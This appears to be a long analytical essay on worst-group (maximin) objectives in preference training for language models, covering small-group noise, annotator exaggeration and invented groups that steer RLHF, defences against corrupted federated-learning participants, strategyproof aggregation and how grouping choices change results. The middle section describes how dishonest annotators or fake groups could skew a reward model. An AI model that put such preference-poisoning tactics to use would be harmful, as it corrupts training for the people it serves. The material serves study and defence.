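Mukherjee and colleagues use the lemma to estimate how much data maximin training needs. Their estimate grows roughly with the inverse fourth power of the smallest entropy difference between the worst-off group and any other, so halving that difference would multiply the data needed by about 16. Without the lemma, the estimate is unproven. The training algorithm is unaffected, because it picks the group with the lowest computed reward and never uses entropy.

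### When a group is too small to learn from

A small group's reward model is also less reliable because it is fitted to few comparisons. Suppose a minority prefers A to B 60% of the time. With 200 comparisons between the two, there is only about a 0.2% chance that B wins more often than A and the fitted reward ranks them in the wrong order. With 10 comparisons, that chance is 17%, and the chance of a tie is 20%. Averaging limits the damage from a bad estimate for 1% of the annotators because it gives that estimate little weight, but maximin may give it all the weight. The model is then optimized for an error that helps nobody, including the minority. The minimum of many noisy estimates also tends to be too low.

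Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the MaxMin-RLHF film-review trial with minorities of various sizes. The minority's score fell as its share of the data shrank, and the two groups came close to parity only once that share reached about 20%.

Accuracy depends on how many comparisons a group supplies, so that 20% is not a general threshold. Even 1% of a million comparisons is 10,000. A 5% minority may pose no difficulty for a developer with a large dataset, but if the dataset is small, even a group of 30% may supply too little data.

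SharedRep-RLHF lets a small group benefit from everybody's data by changing the structure of the reward model. A standard reward model turns a prompt and answer into a long list of numbers (768 for the smallest GPT-2) and multiplies each by a weight. MaxMin-RLHF has to learn all these weights separately for each group. Mukherjee and colleagues add a layer that first compresses the list to K traits, such as brevity or correctness, and they train that layer on the comparisons from all groups. Each group then needs only K weights of its own. If K is 2, ten comparisons from a minority have to determine only two weights, instead of 768 with the smallest GPT-2.

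The accompanying theory overstates the benefit. According to one lemma, the error for every group shrinks with the size of the whole dataset, whatever the group's own share. This can't be right in general, because a group's weights on the traits have to be estimated from its own choices. If a group supplies a single comparison, a million comparisons from other people won't reveal whether it cares more about brevity or correctness. The proof treats the estimation error as the same for all groups.

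In the main experiments, the researchers simulated two groups and varied the minority's share. For film reviews, the majority wanted brevity, while the minority's score was based 70% on positive sentiment and 30% on brevity. For school mathematics problems, correctness made up 20% of each group's score. The rest rewarded short answers for the majority and long, step-by-step answers for the minority. The table gives the minority's average score on each task.

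| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | Mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Maximin training on the true rewards scored 0.808 for reviews and 0.415 for mathematics. For reviews, sharing traits closed nearly half of the gap when the minority's share was 1%. Reducing that share from 20% to 1% lowered the minority's score by 12% under MaxMin-RLHF and by 5% under SharedRep-RLHF. For mathematics, sharing traits more than doubled the minority's score at a 5% share but lowered it at 15% and 20%. Once a group has enough data of its own, representing its preferences with a few common traits can do more harm than good.

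The majority's results on reviews are more surprising. It supplied at least 80% of the data and wanted only brevity, yet it scored between 0.445 and 0.592 under MaxMin-RLHF, compared with 0.848 when the model was trained on the true rewards. A poor estimate of the minority's reward could explain these low scores, since training that followed the estimate would harm the majority as well. With shared traits, the majority scored between 0.670 and 0.767. Its average score rose at every minority share, but at 1%, 5% and 10% its answers beat those of the model trained on true rewards less often than under MaxMin-RLHF.

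These tests favour the remedy because each pair of simulated groups was designed to share a trait. A minority would gain less if it cared about something nobody else notices, such as the correct use of honorifics in its language, because the other groups' comparisons would contain little information about that concern.

In a third test, on conversations with a chat assistant, the minority wanted only helpfulness and the majority wanted mostly harmlessness. The majority had the lower score, so maximin should have protected it. With a minority of 1%, sharing traits raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 and lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. Mukherjee and colleagues count the minority's gain as a success, but the result was worse by the maximin standard because the lowest score fell.

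## Can an extreme or dishonest group control the result?

A group with strong preferences, however small, can pull a worst-group objective a long way towards what it wants. Its members may dislike the alternatives as much as their choices suggest, they may be exaggerating, or someone may have invented the group to gain influence. Maximin treats all three cases the same way because it depends only on the reported rewards.

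### One report, three kinds of group

In an invented example, a model has one setting x between 0 and 1, such as how bluntly it answers. Group A's utility is 1 − x and group B's is x. Maximin picks x = 0.5, which gives each group a utility of 0.5.

Now suppose B reports a utility of 1 − 3(1 − x). It still scores its favourite setting at 1, but claims to lose three times as much as it does when the model moves away from that setting. The two reported utilities are equal at x = 0.75, which becomes the maximin choice. B's true utility rises to 0.75 and A's falls to 0.25. Group size still doesn't matter, so the result would be the same if B were only 1% of the population.

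Averaging isn't immune to exaggeration either.

| Rule | Both groups honest | B triples its losses | B multiplies its losses by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Average, equal weights | every x ties | 1 | 1 |
| Average, weighted 99 to 1 for A | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An equally weighted average moves all the way to 1, further than maximin does. If A outnumbers B by 99 to 1 and each person counts equally, the result stays at 0 until B multiplies its losses by more than 99. A small group therefore gains nothing from moderate exaggeration under a population-weighted average, but it gains from even slight exaggeration under maximin.

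If group A multiplies its reported losses by j and group B by k, maximin picks x = k/(j + k). An honest group facing one that exaggerates therefore has a reason to exaggerate too, and if both triple their losses, the result returns to 0.5. Either group can also do better by reporting losses that don't rise in a straight line. For example, B can veto every setting except its favourite, x = 1, by rating all the others at −1. Maximin then picks 1, because any other setting leaves the lowest reward at −1.

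If 1 − 3(1 − x) is B's true utility, then x = 0.75 gives both groups 0.25, which is the kind of outcome supporters of maximin want, whereas x = 0.5 would leave B at −0.5. If B is made up and every real person belongs to A, the right setting is x = 0, and the fake group's report lowers everybody's utility from 1 to 0.25.

MaxMin-RLHF clusters annotators by their choices, so fake accounts have to be numerous enough to form one of the clusters. Adding more accounts after that has no further effect, and neither does entering the same group twice, because a second copy doesn't change the minimum. Under an average that weights groups equally, a second copy would double the group's weight.

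The weights in the game version of maximin don't show which group is exaggerating. With honest reports, A and B each have a weight of ½. When B reports three times its true losses, its weight falls to ¼, because each unit of weight on B now has three times the effect. A developer who looked for dishonest groups among those with the largest weights would investigate A instead of B.

### Exaggerating through comparisons

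Annotators can exaggerate their preferences only through their choices between answers. To triple a reward gap of 1, a group has to pick its preferred answer 95% of the time instead of 73%, and those choices look the same as those of a group that is choosing more carefully.

Whether exaggerating helps a group depends on where the developer sets the zero point of each group's rewards. B's reported reward of 1 − 3(1 − x) applies when each group's best answer is set to 1. If each group's worst answer is set to 0 instead, tripling the gap makes B's reward 3x, and the maximin result becomes x = 0.25, which halves B's utility. B would then do better to understate its preferences. By choosing almost at random, it could lower its reported reward to x/3, which would again give x = 0.75.

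Fixing both ends of the scale rules out both tricks, but a group can still misreport its utilities in between. If B claims a utility of x³, which also runs from 0 to 1, the result is about 0.68.

If two groups want opposite answers to a single question and the model can't distinguish between the groups, a rule that minimises the highest preference loss gives the two answers equal probability. It does so whether the second group chooses its preferred answer 60% or 99% of the time, so that group gains nothing by exaggerating. An invented group can still do damage because it stops the model from learning the real annotators' preference, as would a group that chose answers at random.

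### Evidence from federated learning

In federated learning, many devices train one shared model without sending their data to a central server. Each device computes an update from its own data, and the server combines the updates. Some methods give extra weight to devices with high losses, so that the model also works for people whose data is unusual.

In *Ditto*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2021) tested such a method, tilted empirical risk minimisation. One of its special cases minimises the highest loss of any device. They gave wrong labels to a random subset of devices and measured accuracy on the honest ones. The table gives the percentages for two image datasets.

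| Corrupted devices | Clothing, averaging | Clothing, extra weight on high losses | Handwriting, averaging | Handwriting, extra weight on high losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1 | 90.9 | 80.4 | 80.9 |
| 20% | 89.7 | 75.1 | 77.3 | 63.6 |
| 50% | 85.5 | 63.7 | 72.7 | 56.2 |
| 80% | 75.3 | 54.7 | 57.4 | 47.8 |

Giving extra weight to high losses made almost no difference to average accuracy when the data was clean. When a fifth of the devices were corrupted, averaging lost 1.4 and 3.1 points, while the weighted method lost 15.8 and 17.3. These figures come from the mildest of three settings, and accuracy fell further as the weight increased.

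Unusual but honest data and bad data both produce high losses. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *FedPCA*, using participants with common data, rare data or wrong labels. On a dataset of brain scans, a fair method gave more weight to participants with rare data, but also to those with wrong labels, and it performed worse than plain averaging. Adding a method that guards against bad labels reduced the weight of both groups. Wu and colleagues point out that the two groups' losses can overlap completely, and then no rule based on loss alone can separate them.

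Dishonest participants can also take advantage of the extra weight that a fair rule gives to high losses. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies q-fair learning, in which each participant multiplies its update by its own loss raised to the power q. At q = 1, the value used in the paper's tests, a participant with twice the loss has twice the influence. If the server receives only the product, it can't distinguish an honest participant with a high loss from one that has simply enlarged its update.

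In each round of their experiments, 10 honest participants sent updates and the researchers added four invented updates. They tried seven kinds of attack on four datasets, with five runs of each. Without a defence, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs, fell from 77% to about 14% under three of the attacks. Random guessing would score 10%. The next table gives accuracy under whichever attack did the most harm.

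| Dataset | Filter based on update size | Best earlier method | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 12.2 | 43.8 | 73.9 |
| MNIST (digits) | 14.8 | 88.5 | 92.4 |
| EMNIST (characters) | 28.7 | 61.2 | 78.3 |
| AG News (news articles) | 26.7 | 64.4 | 77.8 |

The size filter's figures leave out the two or three runs per dataset that collapsed, so its actual performance is worse than this. FUSE does better because it checks each update's content as well as its size. The server keeps 20 trusted, correctly labelled examples of each class and works out what update each class would produce. It then rejects updates that are implausibly large or that no mixture of those classes could explain. In the attacked runs, this removed between 0% and 9.7% of the honest high-loss updates. With no attack, FUSE was 1.2 to 2.6 points less accurate than the best alternative on three datasets and slightly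 more accurate on CIFAR-10.

These results apply most directly to preference methods that prioritize the group with the highest loss. A corrupted group would control the result of MaxMin-RLHF only if its fitted rewards were also low, and random labels don't guarantee that. Image labels also have right answers, so the researchers knew which participants were corrupted, but a developer has no right answers to check a group's unusual preferences against.

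### Discarding outliers

The obvious defence is to give less weight to groups that don't fit. Li, Ngai and colleagues (2022), in *Auto-weighted Robust Federated Learning with Corrupted Data Sources*, choose participants' weights α_i together with the model, by minimising

Σ α_i × L_i + (λ/2) × Σ α_i² / m_i

Here L_i is a participant's loss, m_i is its number of examples, and the weights sum to one. The first term favours participants with low losses, and the second spreads the weight out. Suppose three participants have m examples each and losses of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7. The third gets no weight unless λ/m is above 0.8, whereas a rule that follows the highest loss would give it all the weight.

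The method assumes that corrupted participants have higher losses than honest ones under the best shared model. If the third participant is an honest minority, the defence removes the people a worst-group objective is meant to protect.

Estimating each judge's reliability has a similar problem when the only standard is agreement with the others. In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combine the moral judgements of several language models this way. They want to distinguish plausible dissent from poor performance, but their formula gives more influence to judges whose scores track the consensus. If a judge consistently disagreed, the formula would even reverse its scores, so that its approval counted as evidence against an action. Reversing the scores might be reasonable for a faulty instrument, but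 it would be a strange way to treat a minority with different values.

More selective filters need information other than the losses. Wu and colleagues measure how cleanly a participant's data separates into clusters inside the model, which doesn't depend on the labels. When the loss is high, poor separation suggests that the data is rare, and clean separation suggests that the labels are wrong. With preference data, however, a high loss and clean separation could equally come from people who understand the question and disagree with the majority about the answer.

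FUSE has a related limitation, because its theory assumes that honest participants agree on what each class looks like and differ only in how often they see it. Groups of annotators disagree about which answers are good, so somebody would have to supply trusted examples of legitimate preferences. The filter would then reject groups whose preferences no mixture of those examples could explain. FUSE also uses its whole rejection budget in every round, so a developer who overestimates the number of attackers will discard honest participants.

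A minimum group size makes it harder to invent a group. With 10,000 real annotators, a threshold of 1% requires about 100 fake accounts and a threshold of 5% about 530. But the higher threshold also excludes a real group of 300, whose members then count only as part of some larger group, if at all. Checking that annotators are real people is a better defence against invented groups, because it needn't exclude small groups. Neither measure stops groups that meet the minimum size from exaggerating.

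### Rules that give no reward for lying

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor a method that maximises estimated average welfare is strategyproof.

Their example for the second method has two annotators and two answers. The first annotator cares only about one feature of an answer, and the second cares only about another. Answer a has 0.5 of each feature, while answer b has 0.75 of the first and none of the second. If both annotators are honest, a wins because its total utility is 1 and b's is 0.75. But if the first annotator pretends to dislike the second feature as much as he likes the first, a's apparent total drops to 0.5 and b wins, which raises his true utility from 0.5 to 0.75. Under maximin,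 if the model can mix answers, the same lie would make it give b 40% of the time. The liar's true utility would rise from 0.5 to 0.6, and the honest annotator's would fall from 0.5 to 0.3.

Preventing annotators from gaining by lying can greatly reduce average welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with k annotators, any method that does this (a "strategyproof" method) achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare in the worst case. With 100 annotators, that is at most 1%. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. As they apply it, a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. That voter's favourite may be terrible for everyone else, and the two options may be worthless to everyone.

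Better rules are possible under extra assumptions. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a remedy that assumes each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and that the model can raise or lower the average level of each feature independently. Their algorithm estimates every annotator's weights, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses the model that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. An annotator whose weight is above the median can't move the median by claiming a weight ten times as large.

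The rule is only approximately strategyproof because the weights are estimates. The most anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per person, so 100 times as many comparisons cut this limit to a tenth. With k annotators and d features, the bound on lost welfare has two parts, which grow with √(d/k) and k√(d/n). Adding annotators reduces the first part but increases the second unless each annotator also supplies more comparisons.

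These bounds concern average welfare, and the first relies on the median being close to the mean. The two are not close when a small group cares intensely about something everyone else ignores. If 1% of annotators give correct honorifics a weight of 50 and the rest give them 0, the mean is 0.5 but the median is 0. In the opening example, if B is 1% of the annotators, the median annotator belongs to A, so the model sets x to 0 and B gets nothing. The median resists manipulation because it ignores how strongly people feel, but for the same reason it does not protect a minority as maximin does.

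Wojtowicz and colleagues, who also assume that utilities are linear, describe strategyproof rules in terms of menus. A rule is strategyproof if and only if each person's menu of possible results depends only on other people's reports, and the rule always gives them their favourite result from that menu. Maximin fails this test in the opening example. Depending on what it reports, B can get x = 0.5, 0.75 or 0.99, but an honest report gets it 0.5, which isn't its favourite.

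Voting by issues is a family of rules under which exaggeration has no effect. The model settles each question by a vote on which answer people prefer, so only the direction of a preference counts. An extra vote for an answer can never make that answer less likely.

Random dictatorship is a special case. For each question, the rule picks a person at random, with chances that the developer fixed in advance, and answers as that person would want. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can give each person the same expected welfare as this lottery, exactly or as closely as the developer likes. They also measured how much less total welfare the rule produces than the model that maximises it, when everybody has the same chance of being picked. The majority margin in the table is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a question.

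| Dataset | Welfare lost | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Chatbot answers | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food donation | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

Random dictatorship loses more welfare the more evenly people split. Comparing it with the welfare-maximising model is somewhat unfair, because that model needs honest reports but gives people a reason to lie. The loss can be much larger than in these datasets. In the worst case, a small group has a very strong preference and a large majority has a weak preference the other way, so random dictatorship nearly always follows the majority and harms the minority badly.

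Ordinary preference training is close to this lottery. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, if users ask the same mix of questions as in training, a model trained on pooled comparisons gives the same expected welfare as answering each question the way a randomly chosen annotator did. When people always choose the answer they prefer, pooled training is also strategyproof. Replacing it with maximin therefore gives small groups more protection but gives everybody a reason to misreport.

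Another option is to choose a group by lottery and use its favourite answer. If A and B have equal chances, the average setting is 0.5, the same as under honest maximin, and B can't change it by exaggerating. But an invented group would get the same chance as a real one, and the lottery never picks a compromise that no group ranks first. Suppose two groups each value their own favourite answer at 1, the other's favourite at 0 and a third answer at 0.9. The lottery gives each group 0.5 on average, while maximin picks the third answer and gives each 0.9.

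### Is a sincere group's veto a defect?

These defences don't settle what to do about a small group that reports its preferences honestly. One answer is that the developer intended to protect such groups by giving them this much influence. Anyone who chooses maximin has decided that a serious complaint from a few people outweighs mild complaints from many. If B's true utility at x = 0.5 is −0.5 and A's is 0.5, then B is the worst-off group, and reducing its influence because it is small would bring back the weighting by group size that maximin replaced. A group may also have extreme preferences because it has much more at stake, as when common medical advice is dangerous for people with a rare condition.

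The other answer is that a group can object strongly without being badly off. Its members may sincerely hate the model's respectful answers about another group's religion, even though they never ask about it themselves. Their comparisons record how much they dislike those answers, but not that the answers are for other people. Under maximin, they could then decide what other people may read. A developer can reject that veto without doubting their sincerity.

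A further objection is that welfare floors sacrifice some welfare. When Wojtowicz and colleagues set each person's floor 5% below that person's best achievable welfare, the welfare lost to floors in the chatbot data again came mostly from a few annotators. These annotators are hard to identify exactly, because two estimates of how each person's participation affects each other person, made from separate halves of the data, had a correlation of only 0.39.

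Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a limit on how much including one person may reduce the average welfare of everyone else. If a developer applied this limit to the groups in the opening example, with x = 0 as the reference point and a maximum reduction of 0.3, B could move the setting no further than 0.3. This would protect A if B exaggerated its report, but it would leave a sincere B at −1.1, compared with 0.25 under maximin.

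The case for the veto is stronger when a group's low rewards come from answers its own members receive. A developer could calculate each group's reward only on the kinds of questions its members ask. The group that objects to answers about someone else's religion would then lose its veto over them, while patients with a rare condition would keep their influence over the medical advice they get. Members could still exaggerate how bad the answers to their own questions are, and some answers, such as instructions for harassing a minority, can harm people who never asked for them. The developer would need separate rules for those cases.

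## What changes when the same people are grouped differently?

A developer can change which model scores best on a worst-group objective just by grouping the same people differently, even if every annotator is honest and nobody's preferences change. The choice of groups is therefore as much a part of the objective as the rule of taking the minimum across them.

### Age, region or both

Suppose a population has four groups of equal size, and three models give them the following rewards on a shared scale. The numbers are again invented.

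| Model | Young urban | Young rural | Old urban | Old rural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The next table gives each model's lowest group average under four ways of grouping these people.

| Grouping | A | B | C | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 6 | 6 | 5 | A or B |
| Age | 4 | 6 | 5 | B |
| Region | 6 | 4 | 5 | A |
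| Age and region | 4 | 4 | 5 | C |

A gives old people only 4, and B gives rural people only 4. Grouping by age counts against A but not B, because each age group averages its rural members with its urban ones. Grouping by region counts against B but not A. Old rural people get 4 from both A and B, and only grouping by both age and region leads to choosing C, which gives them 5. Letting a model mix A, B and C in any proportions wouldn't change the choice under any of these three groupings.

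A developer who wanted to release A could group people by region and report, truthfully, that no group averages below 6.

Measuring regret instead of reward removes only part of the problem. If these three models are the only options, A and B tie whether people are grouped by age or by region, because each has a largest regret of 2, compared with 3 for C. With all four groups, C is the best choice, because its largest regret is still 3, while the largest regret for A and B rises to 4.

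A rule milder than maximin depends on the groups too. Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare*, divide a population into "types", such as people with rich parents and people with poor parents, and score a society as

−(1/θ) × ln( Σ q_s × exp(−θ × U_s) )

where q_s is a type's share of the population, U_s is its expected utility, and θ is the aversion to inequality between types. Near θ = 0 this is the population average, and as θ grows it approaches maximin. In the example, grouping by age makes B better than A at every positive θ, and grouping by region makes A better than B. With all four groups, C beats both only if θ is above about 0.61. So θ settles how much inequality between groups matters, but not which groups matter.

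Wienand and colleagues applied their measure to US birth cohorts and regions, sorting people into types by parental income. Few rankings held across even a narrow range of θ, so they reported the range of ranks each cohort or region could take. A developer could likewise report which model ranks first under each plausible grouping.

### Splitting a group can only lower the minimum

One kind of regrouping has a predictable effect. Suppose a developer splits a group into two parts, with n₁ and n₂ members and average rewards m₁ and m₂. The whole group's average is

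m = (n₁m₁ + n₂m₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

This is a weighted average of m₁ and m₂, so at least one part has an average no higher than m. If the developer splits the lowest group, one of its parts is therefore at or below the old minimum. If the developer splits any other group, the lowest group is still there. Either way, a model's minimum can't rise. The best minimum that any model can achieve can't rise either, because lowering some models' scores can't raise the highest score.

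Merging groups has the reverse effect. If a developer merges everybody into one group, the worst-group objective becomes the ordinary average. Putting each person in a separate group turns it into maximin over individuals, as in Sen's egalitarian rule, and other partitions can place it anywhere between the two. The objective still averages within each group, so a minority inside a group counts only in proportion to its size. If 90% of a group's members get 9 and 10% get 1, the group averages 8.2 and may look well served.

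The result doesn't help with a choice between age and region, because neither grouping subdivides the other. It also doesn't imply that splitting groups always lowers the population's average reward. Suppose one model gives four equally sized groups rewards of 9, 3, 9 and 3, and another gives them 5, 5, 10 and 10. If the developer merges the first two groups and the last two, the pairs average 6 and 6 under the first model and 5 and 10 under the second, so a developer using maximin chooses the first. With all four groups separate, the developer chooses the second, because its lowest reward is 5 rather than 3, and the population's average reward rises from 6 to 7.5.

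The proof assumes that a group's score is the average of its members' scores on a shared scale. Separately fitted reward models may not share a scale, because each has its own arbitrary zero point, so splitting a group could raise the lowest fitted reward. For preference loss, where higher is worse, if the model isn't given the user's group, splitting a group can only raise the highest group loss or leave it unchanged.

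Many changes to group boundaries make no difference. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) shows geometrically which changes matter for models that predict a number from a weighted sum of features. Each group's best weights can be plotted as a point. If the features vary in the same way in every group, the weights that minimise the largest regret are at the centre of the smallest ellipsoid containing all the points. Adding a group moves the centre if the group's point lies outside the ellipsoid, and otherwise changes nothing.

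With a single feature, the ellipsoid is an interval. If three groups have ideal weights of 0, 0.2 and 1, the solution is 0.5, halfway between the extremes. If the developer merges the last two groups, which are equally large, their joint ideal is 0.6 and the solution moves to 0.3.

Mo and colleagues count it as an advantage that worst-group methods don't depend on each group's size in the training data, but this holds only while the group boundaries stay fixed. When two groups are merged, their relative sizes affect the merged group's ideal and therefore the solution. If the group at 1 had been a ninth the size of the group at 0.2, their joint ideal would have been 0.28 and the solution 0.14.

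### Smaller groups look worse by chance

A developer might want to split groups as finely as possible to reveal people whom a coarse grouping hides, but small groups have unreliable averages. The group with the lowest average is then likely to be one whose result is low partly by chance.

Suppose 1,000 annotators each supply one measurement of satisfaction, with a variance of 1, and the developer divides them into groups of equal size with the same true average satisfaction. If the measurements are normally distributed, the lowest group average will fall below the true value by the following amounts.

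| Groups | People in each | Standard error of a group's average | Expected shortfall of the lowest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.32 | 0.79 |

The shortfall grows because each average is noisier and because there are more averages from which to take the lowest.

This bias differs between models, so it can affect which one is chosen. Suppose there are 100 groups of ten people. One model gives every group a true average of 5, and another gives 99 groups 9 and the last group 4.5. The first model's lowest estimated average will be about 4.2, because any of the 100 groups can come out lowest by chance. The second model's will be about 4.5, because only the last group is low enough to come out lowest. The estimates will usually favour the second model, although its true minimum is lower. Maximin training often brings the lowest groups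 level with each other, which makes the bias worse.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found that many measures of how unequally a model performs across groups, including the difference between the best and the worst group, tend to exaggerate the inequality, especially when some groups are small. A model may therefore seem to treat people more unequally by language than by age just because some languages have few speakers. In the UCI Adult dataset, a standard test set for fairness research, some combinations of race and gender have fewer than 50 people, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band have only one. When Lum and colleagues analysed this dataset, the usual measures showed statistically significant differences between groups, but a corrected measure did not.

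They correct the variance of the group averages because its bias is known. On average, the observed variance equals the true variance plus the mean of the squared standard errors. With 100 groups in the table above, the true variance is 0 and the observed variance is about 0.1, so subtracting 0.32², or about 0.1, removes the error. They subtract more when they estimate uncertainty by resampling the data, because resampling adds noise. The minimum is harder to correct because its bias depends on how many groups are truly close to the bottom.

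Developers often leave small groups out of the analysis. Lum and colleagues warn that this may further marginalise the people in those groups.

### The number of clusters

A developer without group labels has to choose how many clusters to look for, as in the expectation-maximisation step of MaxMin-RLHF. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) analyses this choice for reward models fitted to clusters of people. As the number of clusters increases, one part of its error bound grows because each reward model has less data, while another part shrinks because people with different preferences no longer have to share a reward model. The best number of clusters balances these two effects and depends on the dataset.

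*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* reports the most detailed test, using a personalisation method it introduces called P-GRPO. P-GRPO compares each reward with past rewards in the same user's cluster, so that users who are hard to please still influence training, but it has no step that favours the cluster with the lowest rewards. The model also sees a description of the user, so it can give different people different answers. The test therefore shows how much the clusters matter to a method that relies on them, but not how much they would matter under maximin.

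The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, to predict which film a person would watch next. They sorted the roughly 6,000 people in their dataset into clusters by age, gender and occupation. The last column gives the difference in accuracy between the best and worst clusters.

| Clusters | Accuracy | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.0% | 10.1 |
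| 5 | 75.2% | 8.5 |
| 10 | 75.7% | 11.3 |
| 15 | 75.2% | 10.2 |
| 20 | 75.7% | 6.9 |
| 25 | 76.1% | 9.4 |
| 30 | 74.7% | 16.9 |
| 50 | 74.1% | 26.9 |

Accuracy varies by only about 3 points, so a developer who looked only at the average would have little reason to prefer one number of clusters to another. But the gap at 50 clusters is almost four times the gap at 20. Twenty was also the best number in another analysis of how well separated the clusters were, which is some support for choosing the number that way.

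The researchers attribute the large gaps at 30 and 50 clusters to too little data in each cluster. Chance may also explain some of the increase. If they measured each gap across the same clusters they trained on, using more and smaller clusters would widen it even if the model served everyone equally well. They can't have measured the first row this way, because a single cluster has no gap.

They also tested wrong assignments by keeping ten clusters and giving some of the data random cluster labels.

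| Random labels | Accuracy | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.7% | 11.3 |
| 25% | 75.2% | 11.7 |
| 50% | 74.3% | 12.0 |
| 75% | 73.9% | 18.7 |
| 100% | 72.0% | 18.4 |
| Ordinary training, without clusters | 71.9% | 12.5 |

Half the labels can be random before the gap grows much. The paper describes the gap as moving back towards the level of ordinary training as the labels get worse, but with fully random labels it ends about 6 points above that level. This suggests that bad clusters can be worse for equality than no clusters, though the experiments are small and have no error bars, so the exact figures may not be reliable.

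Assigning people to the wrong groups would also hide the inequality that a worst-group objective is meant to reduce. Suppose a share e of the people in the age-and-region example get a random label among the four groups. Under model A, the lowest labelled group then averages 4 + 2e, because random labels pull every group's average towards the population average of 6. Model C still gives every group 5. Once more than half the labels are random, maximin ranks A and B above C, although old rural people still get only 4 from them. If all the labels are random and the groups are large, every group has roughly the population average, so maximin picks a model with the highest average.

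### Searching through overlapping subgroups

A developer could protect both age groups and both regions, instead of choosing between age and region. Each person would then belong to two groups. In the example, this picks C, because A's lowest group average is 4, for old people, and B's is also 4, for rural people.

It fails if another model D gives young urban and old rural people 9 each, but young rural and old urban people only 2 each. Young, old, urban and rural people then all average 5.5, so D beats C, even though 2 is less than any group gets from the other models.

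Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) describe the same pattern in classifiers in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. In their example, a classifier approves only black men and white women. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, it approves half of each gender and half of each race. It looks perfectly fair on either attribute alone, yet it rejects every black woman and every white man. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, whether or not anybody intends it, and they found similar violations when they applied standard methods to real data.

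They propose requiring fairness across a very large family of subgroups. The family can't include every possible subgroup, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong. So the developer has to restrict it to subgroups that simple rules can describe, such as combinations of attributes or weighted scores above some threshold.

Even so, there may be a very large number of subgroups. With d protected attributes there are about 2^d combinations, so 20 attributes give more than a million. Estimating averages for all the combinations takes less data than this suggests, because the sample needed is proportional to d. Doubling the number of attributes therefore only doubles the sample, even though it squares the number of subgroups. This applies to averages taken over the whole dataset, though, and the accuracy of a subgroup's own average still depends on how many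 members it has in the data.

The greater problem is the computation needed to find a badly treated subgroup. An auditor can search for a rule that predicts the classifier's decisions from people's protected attributes. If a rule predicts rejection better than chance, the people who satisfy it are a subgroup with an unusually high rejection rate. Kearns and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, auditing is equivalent to agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that fits the data well even if no rule fits perfectly. Agnostic learning is computationally hard in the worst case even for simple combinations of attributes, so probably no fast algorithm can find the badly treated subgroup every time.

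In practice, ordinary learning methods often do well on problems that are hard in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues set up a game in which a learner proposes a classifier, an auditor finds the subgroup it treats most unfairly, and the learner responds. On a dataset about crime in US communities, with 18 protected attributes and simple regression as the auditor, the game produced classifiers with useful accuracy and roughly equal false positive rates across the whole family of subgroups. But an imperfect auditor can miss subgroups that are treated unfairly.

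These results are about equal rates, which raise the levelling-down objection, but a worst-group objective could use the same search to find the subgroup with the lowest average reward. If the list of groups contains every combination of attributes, the broader groups are redundant, because a group's average can't be lower than the lowest average among its parts. Maximin over all the groups is then the same as maximin over the most specific combinations, where the estimates are least reliable.

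Some measures keep tiny subgroups from dominating by multiplying each subgroup's gap by its share of the population, as Lum and colleagues note. A subgroup with 1% of the people and a gap of 50 points would then count the same as half the population with a gap of 1 point. This stabilizes the measure by restoring the weighting by size that worst-group objectives were designed to avoid. The developer still has to choose which attributes count as protected and which rules can be used to combine them.

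### Guarantees for every named group

The groupwise method of Brodkey and colleagues compares each group with its own benchmark, the best fixed mix of answers for that group, rather than looking for the worst-off group. A group's distortion is the welfare it would get from that mix divided by the welfare it actually gets.

If the groups don't overlap, this would only require training a separate policy for each one. But someone who is both old and rural belongs to two groups and can receive only one mix of answers. Treating each combination of memberships as its own group could create up to 2^K learning problems for K groups, with little data for most of them.

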